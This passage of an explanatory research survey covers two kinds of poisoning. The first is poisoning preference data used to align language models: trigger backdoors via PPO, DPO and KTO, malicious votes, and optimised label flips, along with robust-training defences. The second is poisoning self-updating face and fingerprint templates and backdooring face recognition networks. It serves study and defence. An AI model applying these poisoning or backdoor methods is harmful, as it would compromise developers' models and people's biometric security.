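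Rando and Tramèr thought 5 percent was probably impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that the developers use the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, and that nobody checks the labels. Both assumptions help the attacker.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

DPO trains the language model directly on preference labels, including any false ones, without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that an attacker could plant a similar backdoor by poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or about 212. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then poisons the comparisons for which that model most strongly favours the chosen answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons this way gave an average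 of 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 from poisoning 4 percent at random.

Random poisoning of DPO thus took about as much data as Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO. Most of the advantage came from selecting the pairs, which requires access to the full dataset and good knowledge of the victim's model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models. Attacks without a trigger had to poison far more of the data, 25 percent of the pairs when they were selected and 50 percent when they were random. Lower values of β made the model more vulnerable, which is consistent with the formula.

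In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods more directly and also poisoned the example conversations used for fine-tuning. The table shows how often the trigger made a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, give harmful answers after DPO.

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
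| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean preference training seemed to remove a backdoor from the first stage, but a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues describe the first, second and fourth rows as different ways to allocate a fixed budget, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. The fine-tuning dataset has only 4,500 examples, so 0.5 percent is about 23 examples, whereas 1 percent of the preference pairs is roughly 425. The combined attack therefore used fewer poisoned examples than the attack on DPO alone.

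PPO was more resistant. Poisoning 5 percent of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it worked in the larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, when the attacker had also poisoned 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples. This may partly explain why the earlier attack succeeded at 5 percent, because Rando and Tramèr also fine-tuned on poisoned conversations. However, they state that their attack works without those conversations.

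A mathematical analysis by Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, suggests the opposite. They calculated how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to teach a complete target policy, and found that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the original model. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the analysis covers simple policies without triggers. Its lower bound for DPO also subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so with a large honest dataset the bound can fall below zero and rule nothing out.

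A model can also learn a false preference without showing it in its answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10 percent of the DPO pairs were poisoned. After training, two models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7 and 99.6 percent of the poisoned pairs, but they produced such answers to new prompts much less often. DPO compares only two answers, so the preferred one can become more likely relative to the other and still be less likely than a third.

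Susceptibility varies widely between models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One attack used 3 percent of the preference pairs to teach a model to mention a particular brand or political subject when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four such targets, the attack raised the frequency of these mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. When the trigger was a date, later dates absent from the training data also activated the backdoor, so a defender who finds one trigger may not have found them all.

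### Poisoning by vote

Chatbot users have less control than annotators because they can often only write prompts and vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these votes with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of pairs.

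With 200 malicious votes among 2,000, the model's preference for a false statement about an invented animal rose from 5 to 65 percent on two-option questions. Honest votes did little to dilute the attack. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among about 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34 to 73 percent. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, probably because honest votes on other subjects do not contradict the malicious ones.

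The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000, it repeated false claims in only 16 percent of its answers. Code was an exception, as the model chose an insecure setting in 60 percent of its programs after 200 malicious votes. Under DPO, false answers increased by only about 11 percent in two-option questions and 5 percent in open ones.

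### Calculating which labels to flip

In these experiments, labels are selected at random or by a rule of thumb. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, instead look for the smallest set of label flips that makes the model learn a chosen target policy. They study log-linear policies, in which each answer to a prompt has a list of features ψ and a probability proportional to e^(ψ·θ).

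In this setting, a flip has the same effect at every point in training. If the model currently assigns probability p to the recorded choice, an honest label pushes the parameters θ towards the chosen answer with strength β(1 − p). A flipped label pushes them the opposite way with strength βp. The flip therefore changes the push by β(1 − p) + βp = β, whatever the value of p. The direction and strength of the push are called the gradient, and each flip i adds a fixed vector vᵢ to it. The length of vᵢ is β times the distance between the two answers' features.

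Training settles where the gradient is zero. The attacker calculates the gradient g† that the clean data would produce at the target policy, then looks for the fewest flips that cancel it:

Σ vᵢ = −g†

Suppose the flips have to add up to (0.3, 0.1), and three pairs can contribute (0.2, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Flipping the labels of the first and third pairs gives exactly that total. With thousands of pairs and hundreds of features, finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, and an exact solution may not exist.

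Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms. BAL-A treats the search as finding a nearby point in a grid, with a penalty for each flip. It provably finds the smallest attack under certain conditions, but slows down quickly as the dataset grows. BMP-A is faster and repeatedly picks the pair whose vector best matches the direction of the remaining gap. It provably finds the right pairs if few flips are needed and the vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

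They also derive limits on what any attacker can do. No feature list is longer than 1, so one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. A stricter test uses the largest vector length B and the greatest similarity μ between the directions of any two vectors, which runs from 0 to 1. No attack with K flips can bring the gradient within a distance ε of zero if

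(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 0.2, μ = 0.1 and K = 10, ten flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 0.87. They could cancel one of length 2 if all the vectors pointed the same way. Failing this test does not mean that an attack exists.

BAL-A and BMP-A both found all seven flips of a planted attack on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit posts. BAL-A took 0.69 seconds and BMP-A about 0.0001. The resulting policy was 0.012 away from the target and 0.224 away from the clean policy. Yang and colleagues had chosen the seven flips first and derived the target from them, so a solution was certain to exist. The test therefore doesn't show that attackers could reach a harmful policy of their choice with so few flips. In a neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, which makes an attack harder to plan.

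### Filtering and robust training

Because a flip reverses the direction of vᵢ but leaves its length unchanged, the defender can also calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai use this in two defences. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the longest vectors before training, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. For both defences, they prove a limit on how far K flips can move a log-linear policy from the one trained on clean labels.

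They tested the defences on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped, and measured the divergence from the clean policy. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest vectors, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best case for Trim-K, because it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. Against BMP-A, the defences needed an extra penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, Trim-K reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

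The defender also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defender throws away good data. When few labels are false, the defence can do more harm than the attack.

Methods designed for careless annotators offer little protection against deliberate attacks. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO for randomly mislabelled data, against an attack that made a model less helpful or less harmless when a trigger was present. The average quality score fell by 28.6 points with rDPO, compared with 30.0 with DPO. IPO, a DPO variant that limits overfitting, had the smallest drop, at 22.7 points, but its poisoned models also differed more from clean ones when there was no trigger.

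*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends theoretical guarantees to the case where several agents learn from preferences and an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of those preferences at will. The guarantees hold only if the data covers enough of the agents' possible behaviour.

Developers can avoid preference labels for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as many mathematics problems. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker then has no labels to flip, provided that the developers also control the computers that generate the answers. This does not help with qualities such as tone or harmlessness, which a program cannot check in this way.

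## How can an impostor poison a stored face or fingerprint template?

A phone that uses template self-update adds samples it has accepted to the owner's template. An impostor can exploit this by presenting a series of pictures that resemble the owner a little less each time, until the phone accepts the impostor's own face.

### Why systems update templates

A template recorded at enrolment shows a person on one day and in one light, so a system that never updates its templates tends to reject legitimate users more often over time. Self-updating systems either store accepted samples alongside the old ones or average the two together. Updates can require a closer match than access does, but Lovisotto and colleagues note that current systems generally use the same threshold for both, so that templates keep up with change.

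Supervised updating requires further proof of identity, such as a PIN, before the template changes. Unsupervised updating relies on the match alone, which is more convenient for the owner but easier to exploit.

Apple's Face ID uses both approaches. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may keep the data from a successful match if the quality is good enough, without asking for anything else. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the template. Both kinds of added data expire after a finite number of matches. Apple's other sensors also update their templates through ordinary use, according to its *Biometric security*. Optic ID, the iris recognition in the Vision Pro headset, updates the template after every successful authentication, and Touch ID keeps extending its map of a fingerprint.

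Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Microsoft Windows, leaves it to users to add new face templates. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*, they can add one by selecting "Improve recognition" in the settings and scanning their face again. Lovisotto and colleagues, citing documents they consulted in 2018, report that users had to re-enter their PIN or password first, but Microsoft's current instructions do not mention this step. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* recommends extra enrolments for people who sometimes wear glasses or whose faces have changed, but describes no automatic updates.

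### Why poison a system that one can already fool?

Lovisotto and colleagues object to earlier work in which the attacker could show the sensor any picture. If a printed photo of the owner gets past liveness detection, the check that a real person is in front of the camera, the attacker can use that photo whenever they want access and gains little from poisoning.

In a system with a single threshold, the first accepted disguise already gives the attacker access once. Poisoning makes that access last, because once the template has changed, the attacker can unlock the device with their own face, without carrying anything or doing anything a bystander would notice. Poisoning therefore makes more sense for an attacker whose disguises are laborious or unreliable.

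### How many samples the attack needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed such attacks on programs that watch network traffic for intrusions. Two years later, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, applied the analysis to face recognition. In both cases the system stores the average of its past samples, called the centroid, and compares new samples with it. When a sample x is close enough, the system moves the centroid c towards it:

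c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the number of samples the average is based on. With a growing window, n increases by 1 before each update, so each new sample has less weight than the one before. If the window is fixed, n stays the same, so new samples keep their influence while older ones gradually lose theirs.

The system updates the owner's centroid only with samples that are at most a distance d from it. The attacker's best sample lies exactly d from the current centroid, on the straight line towards the attacker's own centroid. A closer sample would move the owner's centroid less, and the system would not use one farther away.

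With a fixed window, each such sample moves the centroid by d/n, so the attacker needs

nD/d samples

to replace the owner's centroid completely. With a growing window, the first sample moves the centroid by d/(n + 1), the second by d/(n + 2), and so on. After i samples these steps add up to at most d × ln(1 + i/n), which means that the attacker needs at least

n(e^(D/d) − 1) samples

For a template that starts with n = 10 samples, the formulas give:

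| D/d | Fixed window | Growing window, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 64 |
| 3 | 30 | 191 |
| 4 | 40 | 536 |

If the system grants access at the same distance d, the attacker only has to move the centroid to within d of their own average face to be accepted. For D/d = 2, that is half the original distance, which takes 10 samples with a fixed window and at least 18 with a growing one.

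Biggio and colleagues measure similarity by the score 1/(1 + distance) and update the template if the score reaches a threshold θ. A sample must therefore fall within a radius d = 1/θ − 1 of the template to trigger an update. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 shrinks this radius from 1 to 0.25, so an attacker facing a fixed window needs four times as many samples. The formula printed in their paper has θ in place of d, which contradicts their derivation and would mean that a stricter threshold makes the attack easier.

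A growing window is safer but adapts more slowly when the owner's face really changes. Kloft and Laskov tried to avoid this trade-off by changing which old sample the system discards. Discarding the oldest sample or a random one gives the attacker the same steady progress as the averaging rule. Discarding the sample most similar to the new one preserves the variety of the stored data, but the attack still progressed at a steady rate in simulations with 100 stored samples. It was faster when the data had more dimensions, and modern face embeddings have hundreds or more. In high dimensions, it was faster than the attack on the averaging rule.

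All these counts assume that the owner does not use the device during the attack. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of the samples, the poisoning rate, and the system continues to accept all of the owner's. Each malicious sample pushes the centroid away by d/n, while each genuine one pulls it back by 1/n of the distance it has moved. In a fixed window, these forces balance on average when the centroid has moved by

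d × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies one sample in five can keep the centroid at most a quarter of a radius from its starting point. Moving it a full radius requires half of all samples. According to Apple, owners often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day, so an attacker would have to submit the samples quickly, before the owner's unlocks move the centroid back.

### Simulated attacks on stored faces

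Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people with a webcam, 60 times each, in two sessions about two weeks apart. Their system reduced each photo to a short list of numbers using principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which a set of photos varies most. Each template was the average of 10 photos. The threshold for access let in about 1 percent of impostor attempts, and the threshold for updating a template was stricter. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system, including the victim's template, and that the victim made no access attempts during the attack.

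They simulated all 1,560 possible pairs of attacker and victim. With a fixed window, most attacks replaced the victim's centroid after 10 to 20 samples. The system accepted the attacker's own face in 10 to 20 percent of attempts after 5 samples, and in nearly 50 percent for most victims after 10. The victims' acceptance rate hardly changed over the first 5 samples but fell considerably by the tenth. Starting with 5 photos per template instead of 10 halved the number of samples required, as the formula predicts. The growing window slowed the attack greatly, but the attacker's acceptance rate still rose noticeably after a few samples.

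The strict update threshold did not protect the templates. Most people in the test never triggered an update with their own new photos, but the attacker's samples, which were calculated to lie exactly at the threshold, triggered an update every time.

This recognition system was weak even for its time. Before any attack, it accepted several users in fewer than half of their attempts. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to other matching methods, to systems that store several templates per person, and to attackers who know less.

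In an example from *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), the attacker has only a photo similar to the victim's template, perhaps from a social network. The attack takes 14 fake faces, more than an attack with full knowledge would need, but the attacker already has a high chance of access halfway through. The photo must resemble the template closely enough to trigger the first update. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the 2013 experiments used the available photo closest to the victim's centroid, which a real attacker could pick out only with several photos and knowledge of the template.

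An attacker can also poison a classifier with a single image instead of gradually. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues added one calculated image to the training data of a classifier that recognises a phone's owner from embeddings. This made the classifier less reliable, but the attacker needs a way to get the image into the training data.

### Locking out the owner of a fingerprint

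The same mechanism can deny the owner access. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a fingerprint system that stores minutiae, the points where finger ridges end or split. The attacker applies small linear transformations to the victim's recorded minutiae and submits the results as new samples. Each is similar enough to the stored template to trigger an update, and together the updates move the template away from the real finger. The average acceptance rate for the owners' fingers fell by 42.86 percent.

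This attack starts from the victim's own fingerprint data and does not help the attacker gain access. It may also not apply directly to phones. According to Apple, Touch ID maps the angles of the ridges and discards the minutiae data.

### An attacker who does not know the template

Lovisotto and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the attacker has one photo of the victim, does not know the template and cannot feed data into the system digitally. The attacker must also limit failed attempts, since a device may demand a passcode after a few. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the recognition network, the type of matcher and the update threshold.

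The attacker wears glasses whose colours are calculated to shift the embedding of their face towards the victim's. The weaker the disguise, the closer the embedding stays to the attacker's own. The attacker needs disguises that are just strong enough for the system to accept, so that they pull the template as far as possible in the attacker's direction.

Without the template, the attacker cannot calculate how closely a disguise must match it for the system to accept the disguise. However, recognition networks tend to spread people fairly evenly across the embedding space, so this limit is similar for most users. The attacker can therefore estimate it by rehearsing on other people whose photos are available. After 10 such rehearsals, the system accepted the attacker's choice of disguise in 79 to 83 percent of cases. If the system rejects a disguise, the attacker tries a stronger one.

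Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs using the neural networks FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Each template started with 10 photos and had a growing window. The attack counted as a success once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without the glasses. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks.

| Matcher | Weight of stored samples | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
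|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the centroid | Recent ones count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | Recent ones count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Learned boundary (one-class SVM) | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
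| Learned boundary (one-class SVM) | Recent ones count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The nearest-sample matcher is so vulnerable partly because each malicious sample can greatly extend the region it accepts. In a centroid system, a malicious sample at the edge of the accepted region moves that region by only a fraction of its radius d. A nearest-sample matcher accepts anything within d of any stored sample, so the same malicious sample extends the region by the full d. If the attacker's face is 2d from the owner's, one sample can be enough for the matcher to accept the attacker.

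Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack by drawing the glasses onto existing photos, accounting for printing limits and variations in pose, but nobody wore the glasses in front of a camera. They acknowledge that poisoning requires more precise control over the embedding than simple impersonation does, because the exact distance to the template matters.

In the black-box version, the attacker calculates the disguises on a substitute network and uses them against a different one. The success rate after 10 injections then dropped to around 15 percent, with individual results ranging from 5 to 30 percent. For 85 percent of the pairs, the attack failed because the calculation produced no disguise that the target system accepted. Only 2 percent failed because 10 injections were too few. The attacker still had a slight advantage in these tests, because the rehearsals for judging the limit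 used the target system.

### Why the owner may notice nothing

A lasting attack has to leave the owner's access intact, because an owner who is locked out might enroll again, which would delete the poisoned template. In the tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the false reject rate hardly rose during the attack. The false accept rate for other strangers also stayed almost the same, apart from a small increase with the one-class SVM.

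Lovisotto and colleagues report that the system in the 2013 experiments rejected victims much more often, in more than 40 percent of attempts after 5 malicious samples and in over 90 percent after 10. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of enrolment photos, 5 instead of 10, and to the fixed window, which gradually removes the owner's samples. A growing window keeps the owner's samples and adds the attacker's to them.

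Roli and colleagues suggest storing several templates per person to reduce the risk that an attack locks out the owner. But this can also make an attack harder to notice, because a lockout is the most obvious sign that something is wrong.

### Detecting a poisoned template

Early defences looked for unusual movement of the centroid. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes one called template sanitisation. The system compares the current centroid with the one from k updates earlier and restores the earlier one if the distance between them exceeds a set limit. The idea is that genuine updates move the centroid back and forth more or less at random, whereas an attack pushes it steadily in one direction. In an example with one attacker and one victim, the method detected the attack after four malicious samples.

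The attacker can avoid detection by taking smaller steps. With n = 10 and d = 1, the fastest attack on a fixed window moves the centroid by 0.1 per sample. A system that allows at most 0.3 of movement within five updates would stop this attack at the fourth sample. An attacker who moves the centroid by 0.05 each time stays below the limit, but needs 40 samples instead of 20 to cover a distance of 2. Russu considers the defence worthwhile because it forces the attacker to make this extra effort.

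Kloft and Laskov proposed monitoring how often the system rejects genuine samples and stopping updates when this rate gets too high. Lovisotto and colleagues object that their own attack barely changes the rate, and that a phone has no separate set of verified photos on which to measure it. They also object that neither defence was tested for how often it would discard legitimate updates. A man who grows a moustache, for example, moves his template steadily in one direction, as an attacker does.

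Their own detector uses the direction of each update instead of its size. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the owner's centroid and the i-th new sample. The system calculates the cosine of the angle between consecutive differences:

cos = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Poisoned samples all move the template towards the attacker's face, so the cosine between their updates is high. If it exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples from the template.

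Lovisotto and colleagues compared attacks with more than 1.1 million legitimate updates. They made the test harder by grouping the legitimate photos into series that might also point in a constant direction, such as pictures of a person with a beard. The table shows the detector's equal error rate, the point at which its rates of missed malicious updates and false alarms are the same.

| What the owner's photos had in common | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
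|---|---|---|---|
| Age within three years | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Similar head pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses caused about twice as many errors as the other factors. They shift a face's embedding in a consistent direction, especially if they are sunglasses. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that sunglasses were rare in the networks' training data. A system that discards updates showing glasses would fail to adapt to one of the changes that updating is meant to handle.

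In a centroid system, the detector caught more than 99 percent of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6 percent of the attacker's undisguised photos. With a nearest-sample matcher, a single injection was enough for the attack to succeed in 38 to 61 percent of pairs, or more if recent samples had greater weight. The detector needs two updates to compare, so it could remove the malicious samples only after the attacker had had a chance to use them.

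False alarms could also be a nuisance. If everyday updates resembled those in the test, a phone that used FaceNet and updated its template 100 times a day would wrongly flag about eight of those updates. The test did not include an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

### What is known about current devices

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested poisoning through template updates on current recognition networks or on phones. The older results are hard to apply to current devices because Lovisotto and colleagues used ordinary colour photos, whereas Face ID uses infrared images and a depth map, and Windows Hello uses near-infrared cameras. Coloured glasses may look different to these sensors. Both systems also try to detect photos and other fakes, and successful detection would stop an attack before it reached the template.

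The tests used a growing window to resemble Face ID, but Apple's current system differs because added data expires. If the data from enrolment stays while later additions expire, an attacker's sample gives access only for a limited time. The attacker might be able to renew that access, since each successful match with the attacker's face can add new data. Whether this works depends on details that Apple does not publish.

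Research on a separate problem has weakened the assumption that an attacker doesn't know the stored template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered templates by submitting many chosen inputs and seeing only whether the system accepted each one. Faces generated from these templates passed the system more than 98 percent of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) presents a similar attack that uses a face image generator to cut the number of attempts by over 80 percent. Both attacks require digital access to the system and many attempts. A phone that asks for a passcode after five failures does not allow that many.

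Attackers with enough control over a computer may not need the update process. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* describes a demonstration by Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German security company ERNW at the Black Hat conference in 2025. According to TechSpot, they showed that a local administrator can break the encryption of the template database and insert a face enrolled on another computer. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) describes an earlier stage of the work and calls the attack a "face swap".

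The attacker can then sign in with their own face, just as after a successful poisoning attack. This also shows that commercial devices don't always protect the stored file from direct changes. Microsoft's stronger protection, described in *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, creates face templates in an isolated part of the system and encrypts them with keys that only this part can use. This should prevent an administrator from inserting a template directly. It would not prevent poisoning through accepted samples in a system that updates itself, because there the protected software makes the change.

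## Can a face or voice recognition network be poisoned before anyone enrols?

The same network computes every user's template, so a backdoor planted in it could affect all of them, including people who enrol long after the attack. Poisoning a stored template gives an attacker access to only one person's account. Developers often obtain face images, voice recordings or whole pretrained networks from outsiders, any of whom could plant a backdoor.

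Poisoning an open-set recognition network is difficult because the victim is missing from the training data. The stop sign backdoor relied on a label that the network would still use after training, but here the victim has no label, so the attacker cannot tie a trigger to the victim's identity.

### Attacks on a fixed list of people

Early research avoided this problem by attacking closed-set networks, which can identify only the people in their training data. In 2017, Xinyun Chen and colleagues trained such a network to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, describes a reproduction of the attack in which the experimenters pasted the sunglasses onto pictures of 180 people and relabelled the pictures as the target. The trained network correctly identified 97.8 percent of ordinary pictures, and the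 backdoor worked every time.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) credit Emily Wenger and colleagues with showing in 2020 that real objects can also trigger backdoors in face recognition networks (*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*). Most practical systems are open-set, but most published work on face recognition backdoors studied closed-set networks, as Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*.

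### Is poisoned data enough?

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, transferred the closed-set attacks to open-set recognition and found they performed poorly. The networks tested had learned to tell apart groups of 5 to 100 people. With 100 people and digitally added sunglasses, one network rejected 59 percent of genuine matches when its threshold allowed a false accept rate of 0.1 percent. It also failed to link the sunglasses to the target person in 30 percent of cases. Nobody would deploy a network this inaccurate, so the attacker would gain nothing.

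Voth and colleagues solved this by changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. One part of the new loss preserves the network's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the other trains the network to behave maliciously when it is present. Dane had developed the method in a bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). The attacker has to run the training or supply the finished network, because someone who only contributes photographs cannot change the loss.

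Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, came to a different conclusion. They planted backdoors in open-set networks through poisoned data alone, with the usual training loss. Such networks learn with a temporary final layer that holds one list of numbers, or vector, for each person in the training data. If φⱼ is the angle between a picture's embedding and the vector of person j, a common method trains the network to maximise

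e^(s·cos(φ_y + m)) / [ e^(s·cos(φ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos φⱼ) ]

Here y is the person named on the label, the sum runs over everyone else, and s is a scaling factor. The margin m makes the task harder. With a margin of 20 degrees, a picture 40 degrees from the correct person's vector counts as 60 degrees away, so training pulls it closer. After training, the developers discard the final layer and keep the part that computes embeddings.

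The attacker adds a trigger to pictures of many people and relabels them all as one person in the training data. Training pulls these pictures towards that person's vector, so the network learns to place any face with the trigger in one small region of the embedding space. The person whose label the attacker used never has to use the finished system. An accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, which puts the stored template in that region, and anyone who wears the trigger later will match that template. Le Roux and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack.

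The two results conflict less than they seem to. The failed closed-set attacks produced networks that recognised strangers poorly even without a trigger, probably because they had learned from so few people. Le Roux and colleagues started with well-trained networks and continued training them on a poisoned dataset of thousands of people, so normal recognition still worked. Their test also makes the attack easier, because both faces in each pair wear the trigger and the network never has to match a trigger with somebody's ordinary face. They did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

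The attack's success also depended on whether the attacker could change labels. When the attacker could relabel pictures, the success rate was at or near 100 percent on all five types of network. When the attacker could only add a small patch to correctly labelled pictures of one person, the rate on one of the networks was between 0.5 and 7.3 percent, depending on the test set.

An accomplice may not need a poisoned network. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents FIBA, an attack in which the accomplice enrols wearing a trigger that the attacker has calculated for clean networks. This poisons the template database rather than the training data. The evaluation covered six recognition models, five commercial services and three internet-connected devices. FIBA's trigger is larger and more conspicuous than the small patches that work on a poisoned network.

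### One poisoned network among three

A face recognition system usually contains several networks. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes and mouth, which ordinary software uses to straighten and crop the face. A second network, the liveness check, decides whether the camera sees a real person or a photo. A third computes the embedding. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 systems and tested 15 attack scenarios, poisoning only one network at a time.

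Two attacks targeted the detector. One trained it to report a face where there was only a trigger. The other trained it to misplace the eyes and mouth when it saw the trigger, so that the software straightened the face wrongly. Another attack targeted the liveness check by adding a trigger to photos of photos and labelling them as live.

Tested separately, nearly all the networks learned their backdoors. The best success rates were 99.3 and 99.6 percent for the two attacks on detectors, and the liveness checks accepted 99.9 to 100 percent of fakes that carried the trigger. But a trigger that fools one network still has to get past the other two. Le Roux and colleagues therefore calculated a survival rate for the whole system:

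survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

Each factor counts only faces that passed the previous stage. The table shows results for one of the 20 systems. The "wave" is a faint striped pattern over the whole trigger area, which in most of these attacks is the entire face.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
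|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (misplaced eyes and mouth) | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (misplaced eyes and mouth) | Small patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (invented face) | Wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
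| Embedding network | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding network | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None (FIBA) | Calculated mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Poisoning the detector, which does not identify people, gave the highest survival rate, 93.4 percent. The poisoned embedding network matched 97.8 percent of the pairs with a small patch, but the clean liveness check had already rejected about four in five of those faces as fake, although they were pictures of live people.

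The formula counts detection and the liveness check only once, so it gives the attacker's chances after the accomplice has enrolled. The accomplice must pass the same checks to enrol. With the patch on a poisoned embedding network, enrolling would take about five attempts on average if the attempts were independent.

The figures for the wave pattern probably overstate the effect of poisoning. When only the liveness check was poisoned, the clean embedding network matched 89.6 percent of pairs with the wave, compared with 95.3 percent for a poisoned embedding network. The two tests used different pictures, but a pattern that covers the whole face seems to hide much of what distinguishes people. Running the wave through an entirely clean system would show how much the poisoning adds. Poisoning clearly contributes to the small patch's effect, since the match rate was 2.9 percent with the clean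 embedding network and 97.8 percent with the poisoned one.

Some systems also reject poor-quality pictures. In a preliminary test, a quality check reduced the wave's survival rate from 71.3 to 29.8 percent but raised the patch's from 19.8 to 51.3 percent. The liveness check accepted a much larger share of the patched faces that passed the quality check.

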